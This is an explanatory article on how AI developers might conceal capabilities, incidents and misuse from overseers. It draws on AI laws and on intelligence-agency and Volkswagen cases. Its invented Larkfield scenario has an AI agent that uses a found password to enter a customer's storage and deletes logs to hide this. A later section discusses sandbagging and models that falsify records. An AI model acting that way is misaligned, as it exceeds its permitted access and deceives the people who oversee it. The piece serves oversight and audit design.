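# Concealment of capabilities, incidents and misuse from auditors and boards at AI developers

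## Who oversees an AI developer, and what they must be told

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or attacking computer networks without human direction. After release, they watch for malfunctions, break-ins and misuse. Boards of directors, outside testing organisations and government regulators all help oversee the companies, and all depend on what the companies' own staff find, record and report.

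Concealment means knowingly keeping information from an overseer who has a right to it or has asked about it. An overseer is any person or body entitled or assigned to check a developer. A developer can conceal a capability, an incident or misuse by staying silent, disclosing selectively or making a false statement. Capabilities are what a model can do, including what it does only after skilled prompting or with its safeguards off. An incident is an event in which a model or a security failure caused, or nearly caused, harm or unauthorised access. Misuse is harmful or forbidden use of a model by a customer, an outsider or the developer's own staff.

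### What each overseer can demand

The board has the widest formal reach. Directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, can ordinarily ask management for company records, and may delegate this work to a safety committee. But few rules tell managers which safety facts they must bring to the board without being asked. Illinois adopted one such rule in July 2026 as part of its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must give its officers and directors quarterly summaries of what employees have disclosed through an anonymous internal channel. These summaries cover what employees chose to report, but not test results or incidents about which nobody complained.

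An external evaluator is an outside body that tests models or reviews a developer's risk claims, usually under contract. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that these contracts are typically bespoke, that the public rarely sees their terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Government testing institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also work by agreement with the developer, though they have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. An evaluator who works by agreement is entitled to a fact only if the contract requires the developer to disclose it or the evaluator thought to ask for it.

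An auditor uses non-public information to verify a company's claims and practices against a standard. No American AI law requires such audits yet. DLA Piper (2026) calls the Illinois Act the only one that will, although a draft federal bill would have the government license auditing bodies. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois Act will require large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to hire an independent auditor every year. *SB0315* (Illinois General Assembly), the text of the Act, gives the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the Act. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

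The developer may still forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents, and may insist that the auditor read them on the premises. The state gets less information than the auditor did, because the company sends officials a redacted copy of the audit report, and officials who request access to the report also get a redacted version under the law.

American regulators mostly work from reports that developers send in. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) is already in force and requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but neither law takes effect until January 2027. California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of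 catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

In California, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same is true of loss of control. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to events that actually result in harm. A developer whose most valuable model was stolen could therefore comply with the reporting rule without telling the Office of Emergency Services if the theft caused no death or injury, though an overseer who learned of it later might feel deceived.

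The European Commission has much stronger powers over providers of general-purpose models, and has been able to use them since 2 August 2026, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it can demand the provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, including its source code, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do this. The Commission can also order an evaluation to investigate systemic risks without first finding the provider's answers insufficient.

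Courts get involved late, after a regulator has set a fine or someone has filed a lawsuit. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the Commission has set. In the American states, the attorney general sues the developer and a judge can then compel it to produce documents, but somebody must first have enough evidence to bring the case. Legislatures can summon witnesses, but otherwise they see only what officials forward to them. In California, that includes an annual report, starting in 2027, with incidents in anonymised and aggregated form.

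### From the event to the published finding

Information about an incident passes through eight stages on its way to the public: event, detection, record, classification, escalation, disclosure, verification and publication. An invented case shows how much depends on the middle stages.

Late on a Friday, an AI agent, a model that can run commands by itself, is repairing software inside a developer called Larkfield. It finds a password in an old file, uses it to open a customer's storage area, and deletes the log lines that would have shown this. A monitoring program detects the gap in the log, and an engineer reads the alert on Monday. She records the incident in a ticket and attaches the surviving log lines. Her manager then has to classify it, either as a misplaced password, which is routine, or as a model that gained unauthorised access and deleted the evidence.

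A ticket labelled as a misplaced password stays with the security team. If it were labelled as unsafe model behaviour, it would go to the chief executive and the board's safety committee, and the company's lawyers would have to consider whether to tell the customer and the state. Nobody was hurt, so only one of California's reporting categories could apply, which covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Reasonable people could disagree about whether the Larkfield agent meets that test. Six months later, the external evaluator doing the verification asks for every ticket about unsafe model behaviour and does not receive this one, because it lacks that label. The published safety report then mentions no such event.

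Nobody at Larkfield had to lie for this to happen. The manager may have been tired, or may have sincerely thought the password was the real problem. But the label he chose determined what everyone after him saw. This is why safety and security teams hold the key position. They run the tests, keep the logs, name the events and decide what to report to their superiors. Overseers can question the reports they receive, but will rarely know what to ask about an event the team never reported.

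The teams also work under pressure. Brundage and colleagues describe a conflict of interest in which the company pushes safety staff to narrow a review or sign off early to keep a release date. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) describes a milder pressure, which is that internal auditors may go easy on colleagues to avoid being seen as slowing everyone down. This argument is plausible, though Apollo Research has an interest in it as an external evaluator.

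How a company classifies an incident can determine when the legal reporting period starts. California's 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident, and a company might argue that it hadn't discovered one until someone classified it that way. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident occurred, which invites the same argument, but Government Technology dates them from discovery. Illinois's wording is harder to get around because the period starts when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. An engineer's ticket might be enough to start it, whatever label her manager gave the incident.

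### Five situations that look alike from outside

An overseer who learns of the Larkfield event a year later knows only that nobody mentioned it. There are at least five possible explanations, and some are much more blameworthy than others.

| Situation | What it would look like at Larkfield | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The company does not know | Nobody ever reads the alert | The alert is in the system, but no ticket, message or meeting note refers to it |
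| It knows and is late | The manager understands the case on Monday, and the state hears of it in week five | Dated tickets and messages, with signs of continuing work on a report |
| It lawfully keeps a secret | The published account omits the customer's name and the location of the password | A marked redaction with a stated reason, and a full copy for comparison |
| It tells selectively | The board paper reads "one misplaced password, now replaced" | A true statement, beside an earlier draft that mentions the deleted log lines |
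| It states a falsehood | The company assures the evaluator that no agent has ever left its permitted systems | A record that contradicts the assurance, and proof that the speaker knew of it |

Only selective disclosure and false statements are inherently concealment, and even then someone must have known that information was omitted or false. A late report becomes concealment if someone decided to wait, for instance until after a product launch. Dates alone can't show whether that happened, so an overseer needs the messages in which people discussed timing. The overseer should also hear the company's explanation, since a five-week investigation of a damaged log may be honest work.

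A company that keeps no logs of its agents' activity will truthfully have nothing to report, and an outsider can't tell from the missing records alone whether the company was innocent, careless or deliberately avoiding knowledge. European law partly avoids this problem because the Commission can fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, without proving that anyone meant to deceive. The fine can be up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing it, the Commission must show the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply.

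State laws in California and Illinois forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The laws exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an executive who honestly repeated a claim she could easily have checked might still be liable. The penalties are small for companies of this size. Illinois caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

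In a large organisation, the person who makes a statement is often not the person who knows the facts. Larkfield's security team may tell the company's lawyer that no agent has misbehaved, and the lawyer may then assure a regulator of the same. In the EU, Article 91 leaves the company fully responsible for what its lawyers supply. But to determine who concealed what, an overseer has to establish which individuals had seen the ticket and what they told the lawyer.

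Selective telling is probably the hardest of the five to prove. Auditors and boards can check a false statement, but they can detect an omission only by comparing what they were told with a complete list of what exists, and the company holds that list. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Only the highest is meant to give confidence that a company has not materially deceived its auditor, and they say that level is not yet feasible.

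### Legitimate grounds for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep many things from the public. Competitors would profit from knowing how a company trains its models. Customers' conversations and files belong to them, and privacy law often forbids the company to release them. Some safety findings would help attackers, such as a description of how a tester got past a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of their chemical and biological threat scenarios for this reason. SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the same concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

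Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, even from a court. It generally protects the legal advice but not the underlying facts, so Larkfield could withhold its lawyer's memorandum about the agent but could not use privilege to withhold the log lines. A company that routes an entire investigation through its lawyers can make it harder to tell protected advice from unprotected facts.

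These grounds justify much less secrecy towards an overseer than towards the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so developers have much less reason to leave trade secrets out of them. Under Recital 167 of the EU AI Act, authorities should protect confidential business information, security interests and the integrity of legal proceedings when handling the information they obtain. Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive unredacted audit reports. Illinois is an exception because its redactions also apply to the copy the state receives.

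Companies can use a valid reason for withholding information to withhold too much. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that firms can obstruct the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act by claiming that basic features of a system are proprietary. Overseers can check whether the stated reason fits each redacted passage. A company can fairly black out a customer's name, for example, but seldom the number of times an agent entered that customer's files.

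### When the model misleads the company

In all five situations, somebody at the company has the facts or could find them by looking. A model can prevent this by performing below its real ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging, or by hiding what it has done, as the Larkfield agent did when it deleted the log lines. Brundage and colleagues expect sandbagging to become more likely as systems grow more capable. SB 53 treats a model's deception of its own developer as a separate type of critical safety incident if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

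If Larkfield's monitoring program had missed the gap in the log, the company would have sincerely but wrongly told its board and the state that nothing had happened. An auditor who compared that report with the company's internal records would have found that they agreed, because the model had altered the records too. This comparison can expose a dishonest company, but it fails here, so the overseer needs evidence the model could not have altered, such as the customer's own access logs or a fresh test of the model under different conditions.

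Once the staff discover the deception, the ordinary rules apply again, and a company that knowingly fails to correct a false answer to an overseer is concealing. Oddly, under the reporting statutes in both California and Illinois, a developer that learns more about a critical safety incident after its first report "may" file an amended one, but does not have to.

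## How intelligence services kept facts from courts and legislatures

Investigators know far more about concealment by intelligence services than about concealment by AI developers. Congressional committees, judges and journalists have examined the American agencies since the mid-1970s and have published many of the memoranda and orders that explain what the agencies withheld and why. Britain has a more recent case involving MI5, its domestic security service. Some officials in these cases meant to hide something, while others seem to have misunderstood their own agency's systems, and it has sometimes taken years to tell which.

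### The FBI's "Do Not File" memoranda

From the 1940s to the 1960s, FBI agents secretly broke into homes and offices to photograph papers, and called these searches "black bag jobs". The Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, found that the FBI did this without even the presidential authorisation and Attorney General approval it needed for a warrantless wiretap. The Attorney General therefore had no formal chance to refuse a break-in.

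William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's domestic intelligence division, described the procedure for authorizing break-ins in a July 1966 memorandum. The head of a field office wrote to headquarters for permission, and the director, J. Edgar Hoover, or his deputy approved the request. Headquarters marked the paper "Do Not File" and kept it out of the central records. The field office head put his own note of the approval in his safe and destroyed it after the Bureau's inspectors next visited. Sullivan defended the break-ins as an invaluable weapon against subversion, but he also wrote that they were "clearly illegal", so nobody outside the Bureau could have approved them.

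FBI clerks gave ordinary documents serial numbers, so a missing document left a gap in the sequence, but a "Do Not File" memorandum had no number and could be removed without a gap. Senator Richard Schweiker pointed out at a 1975 hearing that an official could search the central files, find nothing, and truthfully swear to that in court.

The procedure failed because some of the documents survived. Sullivan's memorandum was still among Hoover's office files. The New York field office had kept records of its break-ins at the Socialist Workers Party, and the party obtained them through a lawsuit in 1976. The FBI told the committee about at least 238 entries against 14 domestic targets, but said it could not give an accurate total because no precise record existed.

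The Church Committee blamed weak control of the FBI partly on the pressure of events and on widespread confidence in the Bureau. In 1976 the Attorney General issued guidelines for domestic investigations, and in 1978 Congress created a special court to approve national security wiretaps. Congress extended the court's powers to physical searches only in 1994.

### The MKULTRA files

In 1953 the CIA began MKULTRA, a research programme on controlling human behaviour, in which it gave people LSD and other drugs, often without their knowledge. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, and Sidney Gottlieb, who had long run the programme, destroyed most of the original records in 1973, according to the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington. A senator opening the hearing *Human Drug Testing by the CIA* (US Senate, 1977) said that the records of MK-SEARCH, the successor programme, were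 also gone.

No committee had asked for the files when Helms had them destroyed. He later told the Church Committee that the programme was over and that he wanted to spare outsiders who had helped the CIA any follow-up questions or embarrassment. That may have been considerate, but it also meant keeping the facts from anyone who might investigate later, so concealment was at least part of the purpose.

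The branch responsible for MKULTRA normally kept the financial papers of sensitive projects in its project files. But in 1970, for reasons the CIA could not establish, the branch's Budget and Fiscal Section sent some of them to the archive for retired records along with its other old papers. Helms and Gottlieb therefore missed them in the 1973 destruction of files. CIA officials answering Senate investigators in 1975 also missed them, apparently by honest mistake, because they did not think to search the budget section's records.

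The CIA found the papers in 1977 while answering a freedom of information request, and its new director, Stansfield Turner, told the Senate. He testified on 3 August at a joint hearing, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published as *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977). Turner reported 149 subprojects and work at about 80 institutions, including universities, hospitals and prisons. The vouchers and approvals identified many of the places and payments but contained much less about what researchers had done to their subjects. An overseer who recovers only financial records can learn of a programme's existence and size but may never learn whom it harmed.

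By then the Senate had set up a permanent intelligence committee. In 1980 Congress required the agencies to keep that committee and its House counterpart "fully and currently informed", so members, at least in principle, no longer had to guess what to ask for.

### The NSA before the surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, usually hears only from the government. Because no opposing lawyer is there to point out weak claims, the government owes the judges a duty of candour, which means it must tell them all the material facts, including unfavourable ones. The court's rules also require the government to correct a misstatement as soon as it discovers one, a stricter duty than California or Illinois places on AI developers.

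In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records contained numbers and times, not conversations. Analysts were allowed to search them only for numbers they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. But the NSA also kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its analysts, and its computers compared the list with newly arriving records every day. Officials told the court that every number on the list had met the required standard, but as of January 2009 only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers had met it.

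The error surfaced after the alert list came up at an NSA briefing that Justice Department lawyers attended on 9 January 2009. The lawyers began asking questions the same day, the US government (2009) told the court in a memorandum. Six days later the department notified the court that the searches had violated its order and, in the words of the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things from [redacted information]*, were "contrary to the sworn attestations of several Executive Branch Officials". Judge Reggie Walton responded by demanding the name and title of everyone in the executive branch who had known about the unapproved numbers, and the date each had learned of them.

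The NSA said its staff had taken the court's phrase "archived data" to cover only records already stored in the database, so they thought the standard did not apply to incoming records. It also said that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system, so nobody who reviewed the reports to the court had noticed that the description was wrong. Walton rejected the reading of "archived data" as illogical and wrote that the safeguard had "never functioned effectively". For about six months he made the NSA get the court's approval for each search, except where a life was in immediate danger.

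The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the phone programme in 2014 and reported no evidence of bad faith. Error is also a believable explanation, since large organisations often build systems that no one person understands. But people are supposed to check the facts before making sworn statements, and these officials evidently had not checked enough.

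In October 2011 Judge John Bates found that the NSA had been collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year by intercepting internet traffic, and that the government had described this interception wrongly to the court. He noted that this was the third substantial misrepresentation about a major programme in less than three years. The NSA changed its procedures within weeks.

In October 2016 the government admitted that analysts had been searching some of this internet data for Americans far more often than it had disclosed. The court had forbidden these searches. The NSA's inspector general and compliance staff had already examined the problem, but the government had not mentioned their reviews at a hearing earlier that month. Judge Rosemary Collyer's opinion of April 2017 recorded the court's view that this omission was an institutional "lack of candor". The NSA blamed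 human error and the design of its systems, and stopped the most troublesome kind of collection.

The searches may well have been mistakes. Not mentioning the reviews is harder to excuse, because by then somebody in the agency knew. In all three episodes, though, the government eventually reported itself, and the judges had no other way to find out. In 2015 Congress addressed part of this weakness by ending the bulk collection of phone records and providing for independent lawyers to argue before the court in important cases.

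### The CIA's detention programme

After the attacks of September 2001 the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and subjected some of them to waterboarding and other brutal methods. The Senate intelligence committee had a legal right to know, but until September 2006 the CIA briefed only the committee's leaders on the interrogation methods. It told the other members a few hours before President Bush announced the programme. The leaders could not discuss their secret briefings with colleagues or most staff, so they could do little with the information.

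In 2002 the CIA filmed the interrogation of two prisoners. In November 2005 Jose Rodriguez, the head of its clandestine service, ordered the destruction of 92 videotapes. He has said he did it to protect the officers whose faces appeared on them. The tapes were also potential evidence, and senators were then debating a proposal for an independent inquiry into the treatment of detainees. The *New York Times* revealed the destruction in December 2007. A federal prosecutor investigated it and brought no charges.

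The tapes also led to a dispute between the CIA and the commission that Congress set up to investigate the September 2001 attacks. The commission had asked for information about the interrogations, and the CIA never mentioned the recordings. The agency said the commission had not asked for tapes. The commission's two chairmen replied that their requests had plainly covered them and accused the agency of obstruction. On the CIA's reading, overseers would have to guess that a record existed and ask for it before they were entitled to know about it.

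After the *Times* report, the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, tried to reassure the committee by offering it the cables that described the interrogations. Committee staff read them and found that the treatment had been much harsher than the CIA had described, and in 2009 the committee opened a full investigation covering more than six million pages. In a summary published in December 2014, the committee concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House and the Justice Department, especially about how much useful intelligence the methods produced. It counted at least 119 prisoners, though the CIA had said there were fewer than a hundred. The committee also printed Hayden's April 2007 testimony beside the CIA's records, passage by passage.

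In its formal response, the CIA admitted that it had been unprepared to run prisons, had made serious mistakes and had got some of its claims wrong. But it denied systematically and intentionally misleading anyone, and maintained that the interrogations had produced valuable intelligence. Hayden denied misleading the committee. The committee's Republican minority objected to many of the findings and complained that the investigators had interviewed none of the officials involved. That was a weakness, although a criminal inquiry was under way for much of the time and the investigators had records of earlier interviews. The documents prove that much of what the CIA told its overseers was inaccurate, but they are less conclusive about who knew this at the time.

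The committee's staff had to work on CIA premises, using computers the agency supplied. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said in March 2014 that the CIA had removed roughly 900 documents or pages from these computers in 2010 and had later searched the staff's own part of the network. CIA director John Brennan denied that the agency had hacked the committee. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the staff's files, and Brennan apologised.

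The CIA said its employees were investigating a security breach, since Senate staff had obtained internal drafts that the agency considered off limits. A board that Brennan appointed recommended no discipline and blamed the lack of clear rules for the shared network. Regardless of who was right about the drafts, the CIA had been able to see what the Senate staff investigating it were reading.

### MI5 and Agent X

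In 2020 the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone was investigating an MI5 informant, now known as Agent X, a violent extremist who had used his role to terrorise his partner, "Beth". MI5's policy is to neither confirm nor deny that anyone works for it, but in June 2020 its head of communications, "Officer 2", told De Simone in several conversations that X was an informant. In January 2022 the Attorney General asked the High Court to stop the BBC from naming X. An MI5 deputy director, "Witness A", stated in the case that the agency had kept to its policy throughout.

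*HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025) explains that this false statement helped persuade the court to hear some of the evidence in closed session, without the BBC or its lawyers. In such sessions, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates represent the excluded party, but they may not freely discuss the secret material with it.

The special advocates asked almost everything an overseer could reasonably ask. They first requested MI5's notes of the conversations. The government's lawyers replied that there were none, and that MI5 must have kept to its policy because it would have recorded any departure from it. The advocates then sent eleven more questions, including whether anyone had ever made notes, whether Witness A had himself spoken to De Simone and how confident he was. The answers arrived eight days later, after the court had authorised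 closed sessions and five days before the main hearing.

At least two of the answers appear to have been false. MI5 said nobody had made notes, but Officer 2 later told investigators that he almost certainly had. MI5 also said it had no policy of recording every call with a journalist, but its written policy required staff to write up all contacts with the media. The lawyers declined to obtain statements from the people who had spoken to De Simone, and said the duty of candour did not require it.

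MI5 had treated the missing notes as proof that nothing unusual happened. Carr and colleagues thought the missing notes should have made MI5 less confident of this. MI5 had also relied on the BBC's failure to contradict it. But De Simone had told the court that Witness A's account did not match his memory. He could not add to this because the advocates' questions and MI5's answers were secret from him.

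MI5 repeated the false account to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, where Beth had brought a claim, and in a second High Court case. It also gave the account to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the watchdog that inspects MI5. According to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*, an early draft of an IPCO report contradicted MI5's evidence, but IPCO rewrote it, relying on false information from the agency.

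De Simone had recorded one of the calls. In November 2024 he told MI5 that the BBC planned to report the false evidence, and the government's lawyers replied that MI5 stood by its whole account. The lawyers listened to the recording in December and wrote to the judge within a week.

Two inquiries then cleared MI5 of deliberate deception, one internal and one by Sir Jonathan Jones, a former head of the government's legal service. Jones attributed the false evidence to Officer 2's poor memory and the lack of a written record. He also reasoned that nobody at MI5 stood to gain from lying, particularly since the journalist might have kept recordings. In July 2025 the High Court found serious procedural deficiencies in both inquiries and refused to rely on their conclusions. It also criticised MI5 for explaining itself piecemeal and only after the court had repeatedly intervened.

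The Prime Minister ordered a new investigation under Sir John Goldring, the deputy commissioner at IPCO. Fourteen weeks in, IPCO's *Agent X Progress update* described MI5 as cooperative but called it "surprising" that relevant material was still turning up some four years after the litigation began. Goldring's findings, published in July 2026, were much harsher than the earlier ones. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) reports that Officer 2 had known throughout what he had told the journalist, that others in MI5 had known too, and that the agency's file on Agent X contained evidence that should have prompted questions. The lawyers had assumed that everyone understood the duty of candour and never explained it to the officers whose recollections went into the witness statements.

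According to IBTimes UK's *Why Is MI5 Being Accused of Lying to the Courts?*, Goldring concluded that Officer 2 had "repeatedly told lies", although Jones had argued that nobody had a motive to lie. Officer 2's successor, "Officer 3", had misled colleagues and effectively silenced the team that handled Agent X when its members tried to say the account was wrong. An email from the time showed that Officer 3 understood that misleading the court in this way might amount to perjury.

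MI5 told the High Court that it accepted the findings "without reservation", according to Daily Sabah's *UK's domestic spy agency admits giving courts evidence based on ‘lies’*. One officer had resigned and MI5 had suspended another. Reuters' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the court decided contempt proceedings would not be in the public interest, though it left open the possibility of a police investigation.

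In *Spies and judges*, the legal commentator Green found much of the judges' reasoning unconvincing. They worried that a fine would take money from counter-terrorism and that they were badly placed to test the evidence, but Green thought testing evidence was a court's job. He accepted that the judges could not simply adopt Goldring's findings, some of which remain in dispute.

The July 2025 judgment changed how agencies must present evidence. MI5 had used a corporate witness statement, in which one official speaks for the organisation based on what colleagues have told him. Carr and colleagues said that the person with the most direct knowledge should give the evidence. If an agency uses a corporate statement, the signatory should name the people who supplied each fact and say how he checked it. According to the Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal’s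 judgment on MI5’s false evidence* (2025), the tribunal that heard Beth's claim went further and called for unannounced inspections of public bodies to test whether they are telling the truth.

### The techniques, and what exposed them

Most of these agencies used more than one technique, and several used the same one for different reasons.

| Technique | Who used it | What exposed it | Intent or error |
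|---|---|---|---|
| No record made, or none in the searchable files | FBI, for break-ins | Papers left in Hoover's office and the New York field office | Intent |
| | MI5, which filed no note of the calls | A journalist's recording | Unclear for the missing notes |
| Record destroyed | CIA, for MKULTRA | Financial papers in another section's archive | Intent, partly to shield outside researchers |
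| | CIA, for the interrogation tapes | A newspaper report | Deliberate destruction, disputed motive |
| Narrow reading of a question or order | NSA, on "archived data" | Questions from Justice Department lawyers | Probably error |
| | CIA, on the commission's requests | A newspaper report, then the commission's own list of requests | Disputed |
| Compartments, which limit who may know or discuss a fact | CIA, on the detention programme | The President's announcement, then the committee's reading of cables | Intent to restrict knowledge, disputed intent to mislead |
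| False assurance | NSA, on the alert list | The same Justice Department questions | Probably error |
| | CIA, on the value of the interrogations | Comparison of testimony with internal records | Disputed |
| | MI5, to courts and its watchdog | The journalist's recording | Lies by individual officers, on Goldring's findings |

Asking the right questions was rarely enough to bring out the truth. The special advocates in the MI5 case asked them and received false answers. Concealment usually came to light through a witness, or a copy of the evidence, that the people responsible did not control. The NSA's errors instead came out because lawyers from another department were entitled to attend a briefing and were curious enough to follow it up.

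### How far the comparison carries to AI developers

The overseers in these cases had far more power than most of those who check AI developers. A Senate committee can subpoena documents, and the surveillance court could have ended the NSA's phone programme. An external evaluator who presses a developer too hard may not get another contract. The overseers still took years to learn the truth, so evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill will probably miss more.

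Secrecy law, however, made concealment easier for intelligence services than it is for AI developers. An NSA employee who told a journalist about the alert list would have risked prison, and classification stopped even senators from discussing what they knew. AI developers rely mostly on confidentiality agreements and trade secret law, which are weaker, and some American states now protect employees who report serious risks. Customers and cloud suppliers also hold records of what a model did, so a developer is less likely than the FBI was to have the only copy. This safeguard is weaker for models that a company uses only internally, because there may be no customer with a log.

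The NSA's false description of the alert list lasted about two and a half years, MI5's false account lasted nearly three, and the FBI hid its break-ins for decades. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times in three years. An overseer who discovered a deception that late could still learn something useful, but the developer would have decided to release the model long before.

The cases are also a biased sample, because historians know only about concealment that failed. Surviving copies may seem to expose most secrets only because secrets without surviving copies stay unknown. These five cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often agencies hide things successfully, let alone how often AI developers do. An overseer's failure to find anything does not prove that a disclosure was complete, as weapons inspectors in Iraq also discovered.

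The NSA's explanation probably applies best to AI developers. One team may train a model while others test it, deploy it and monitor its use. An executive who signs an assurance about the model will depend on all of them, so she could easily make a false statement in good faith. The High Court's rule for corporate statements would help, because it would require her to name the engineer who knew each fact and say what she had done to check it. An overseer could then ask the engineer for a first-hand statement. The special advocates in the MI5 case requested such statements from the officers who had spoken to De Simone, and the government's lawyers refused.

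## Whether the reported capability is the real one

An engineer at Larkfield could truthfully swear that the company's model failed every test of writing attack software, even if Larkfield has a model that can write it. She may have tested an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model) than the one now in use. Another team may be working with a stronger internal model that the company has never declared. Her elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, may have been weak. Or she may have run twenty tests and her manager reported only twelve.

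All four can happen innocently, and a reader of the finished report usually can't tell whether they did. Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars behaved differently in the laboratory than on the road.

### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Carmakers must certify that each model they sell in the United States meets limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Regulators mostly relied on laboratory tests, in which the car ran on rollers through a standard driving cycle. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on only during it. American law calls such software a "defeat device". In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn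 About Volkswagen Violations*.

The people who exposed it weren't looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to study how European-designed diesels performed on American roads. The engineers proposed a plan costing about $194,000 with all its options and received about $69,000, according to slides by their research centre, CAFEE (2019).

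Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) reported the results of tests on a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, using portable instruments that measured the exhaust as the cars drove. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes set routes around Californian cities and one trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, between California and Washington State. The Jetta exceeded the nitrogen oxide standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and the Passat by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

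Both Volkswagens passed in the California regulator's laboratory. A car with a broken exhaust system would probably have failed there too, so the laboratory and road results together were much more suspicious than the road figures alone.

Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update. California's engineers tested repaired cars the following spring and found that they still emitted too much. The company did not admit what the software was for until September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its diesels for the next year. The EPA issued its formal notice on 18 September, sixteen months after the road-test report.

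Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, said he was "deeply sorry" and that the company had ordered an external investigation, according to EHS Today's *EPA: Volkswagen Deliberately Tried to Evade Clean Air Standards*. He resigned within days and has denied wrongdoing. The company pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017. Its first large settlement, listed in the EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*, cost up to $14.7 billion.

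Regulators already knew that manufacturers installed defeat devices. The EPA had accused Volkswagen of doing so in 1973, and seven makers of heavy engines in 1998. But the agency still relied on a predictable test that manufacturers could prepare for. The West Virginia engineers tested ordinary cars on ordinary roads, with their own instruments and without Volkswagen's involvement.

An AI evaluator rarely has those advantages. The test usually runs on the developer's own computers, the developer knows who is asking the questions, and nobody outside the company can buy a model it hasn't released. Even with those advantages, the engineers were lucky; according to CAFEE's slides, serendipity "played a major role".

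### When the tested version is not the one in use

The tested and deployed versions of an AI model can differ without anything like a defeat device. A thorough evaluation takes weeks, and the developer may keep training the model in the meantime. Before release, the developer may add safeguards, change the hidden instructions that the model receives with every question, or compress the model so that it costs less to run. The developer may change any of these again after release.

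In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how quickly changes to models can make an audit out of date. Facchini asked models from five providers to make investment decisions about start-ups, and repeated the test three times over 13 months. Of the four models in the first round, providers had retired two and withdrawn another from the service Facchini used. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, in documents they could edit at will. Facchini studied bias, and dangerous abilities might change less or more than bias does. But a board that relies on last year's safety report has no better grounds for assuming that a model with the same name is still the same model.

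One warning sign is a report that gives only a product name, without a version or date. Another is a score that outsiders can't reproduce, which is how Meta's use of a special version of Llama 4 came to light. Meta stood to gain from making its model look stronger, but a developer facing a safety test may prefer its model to look weaker.

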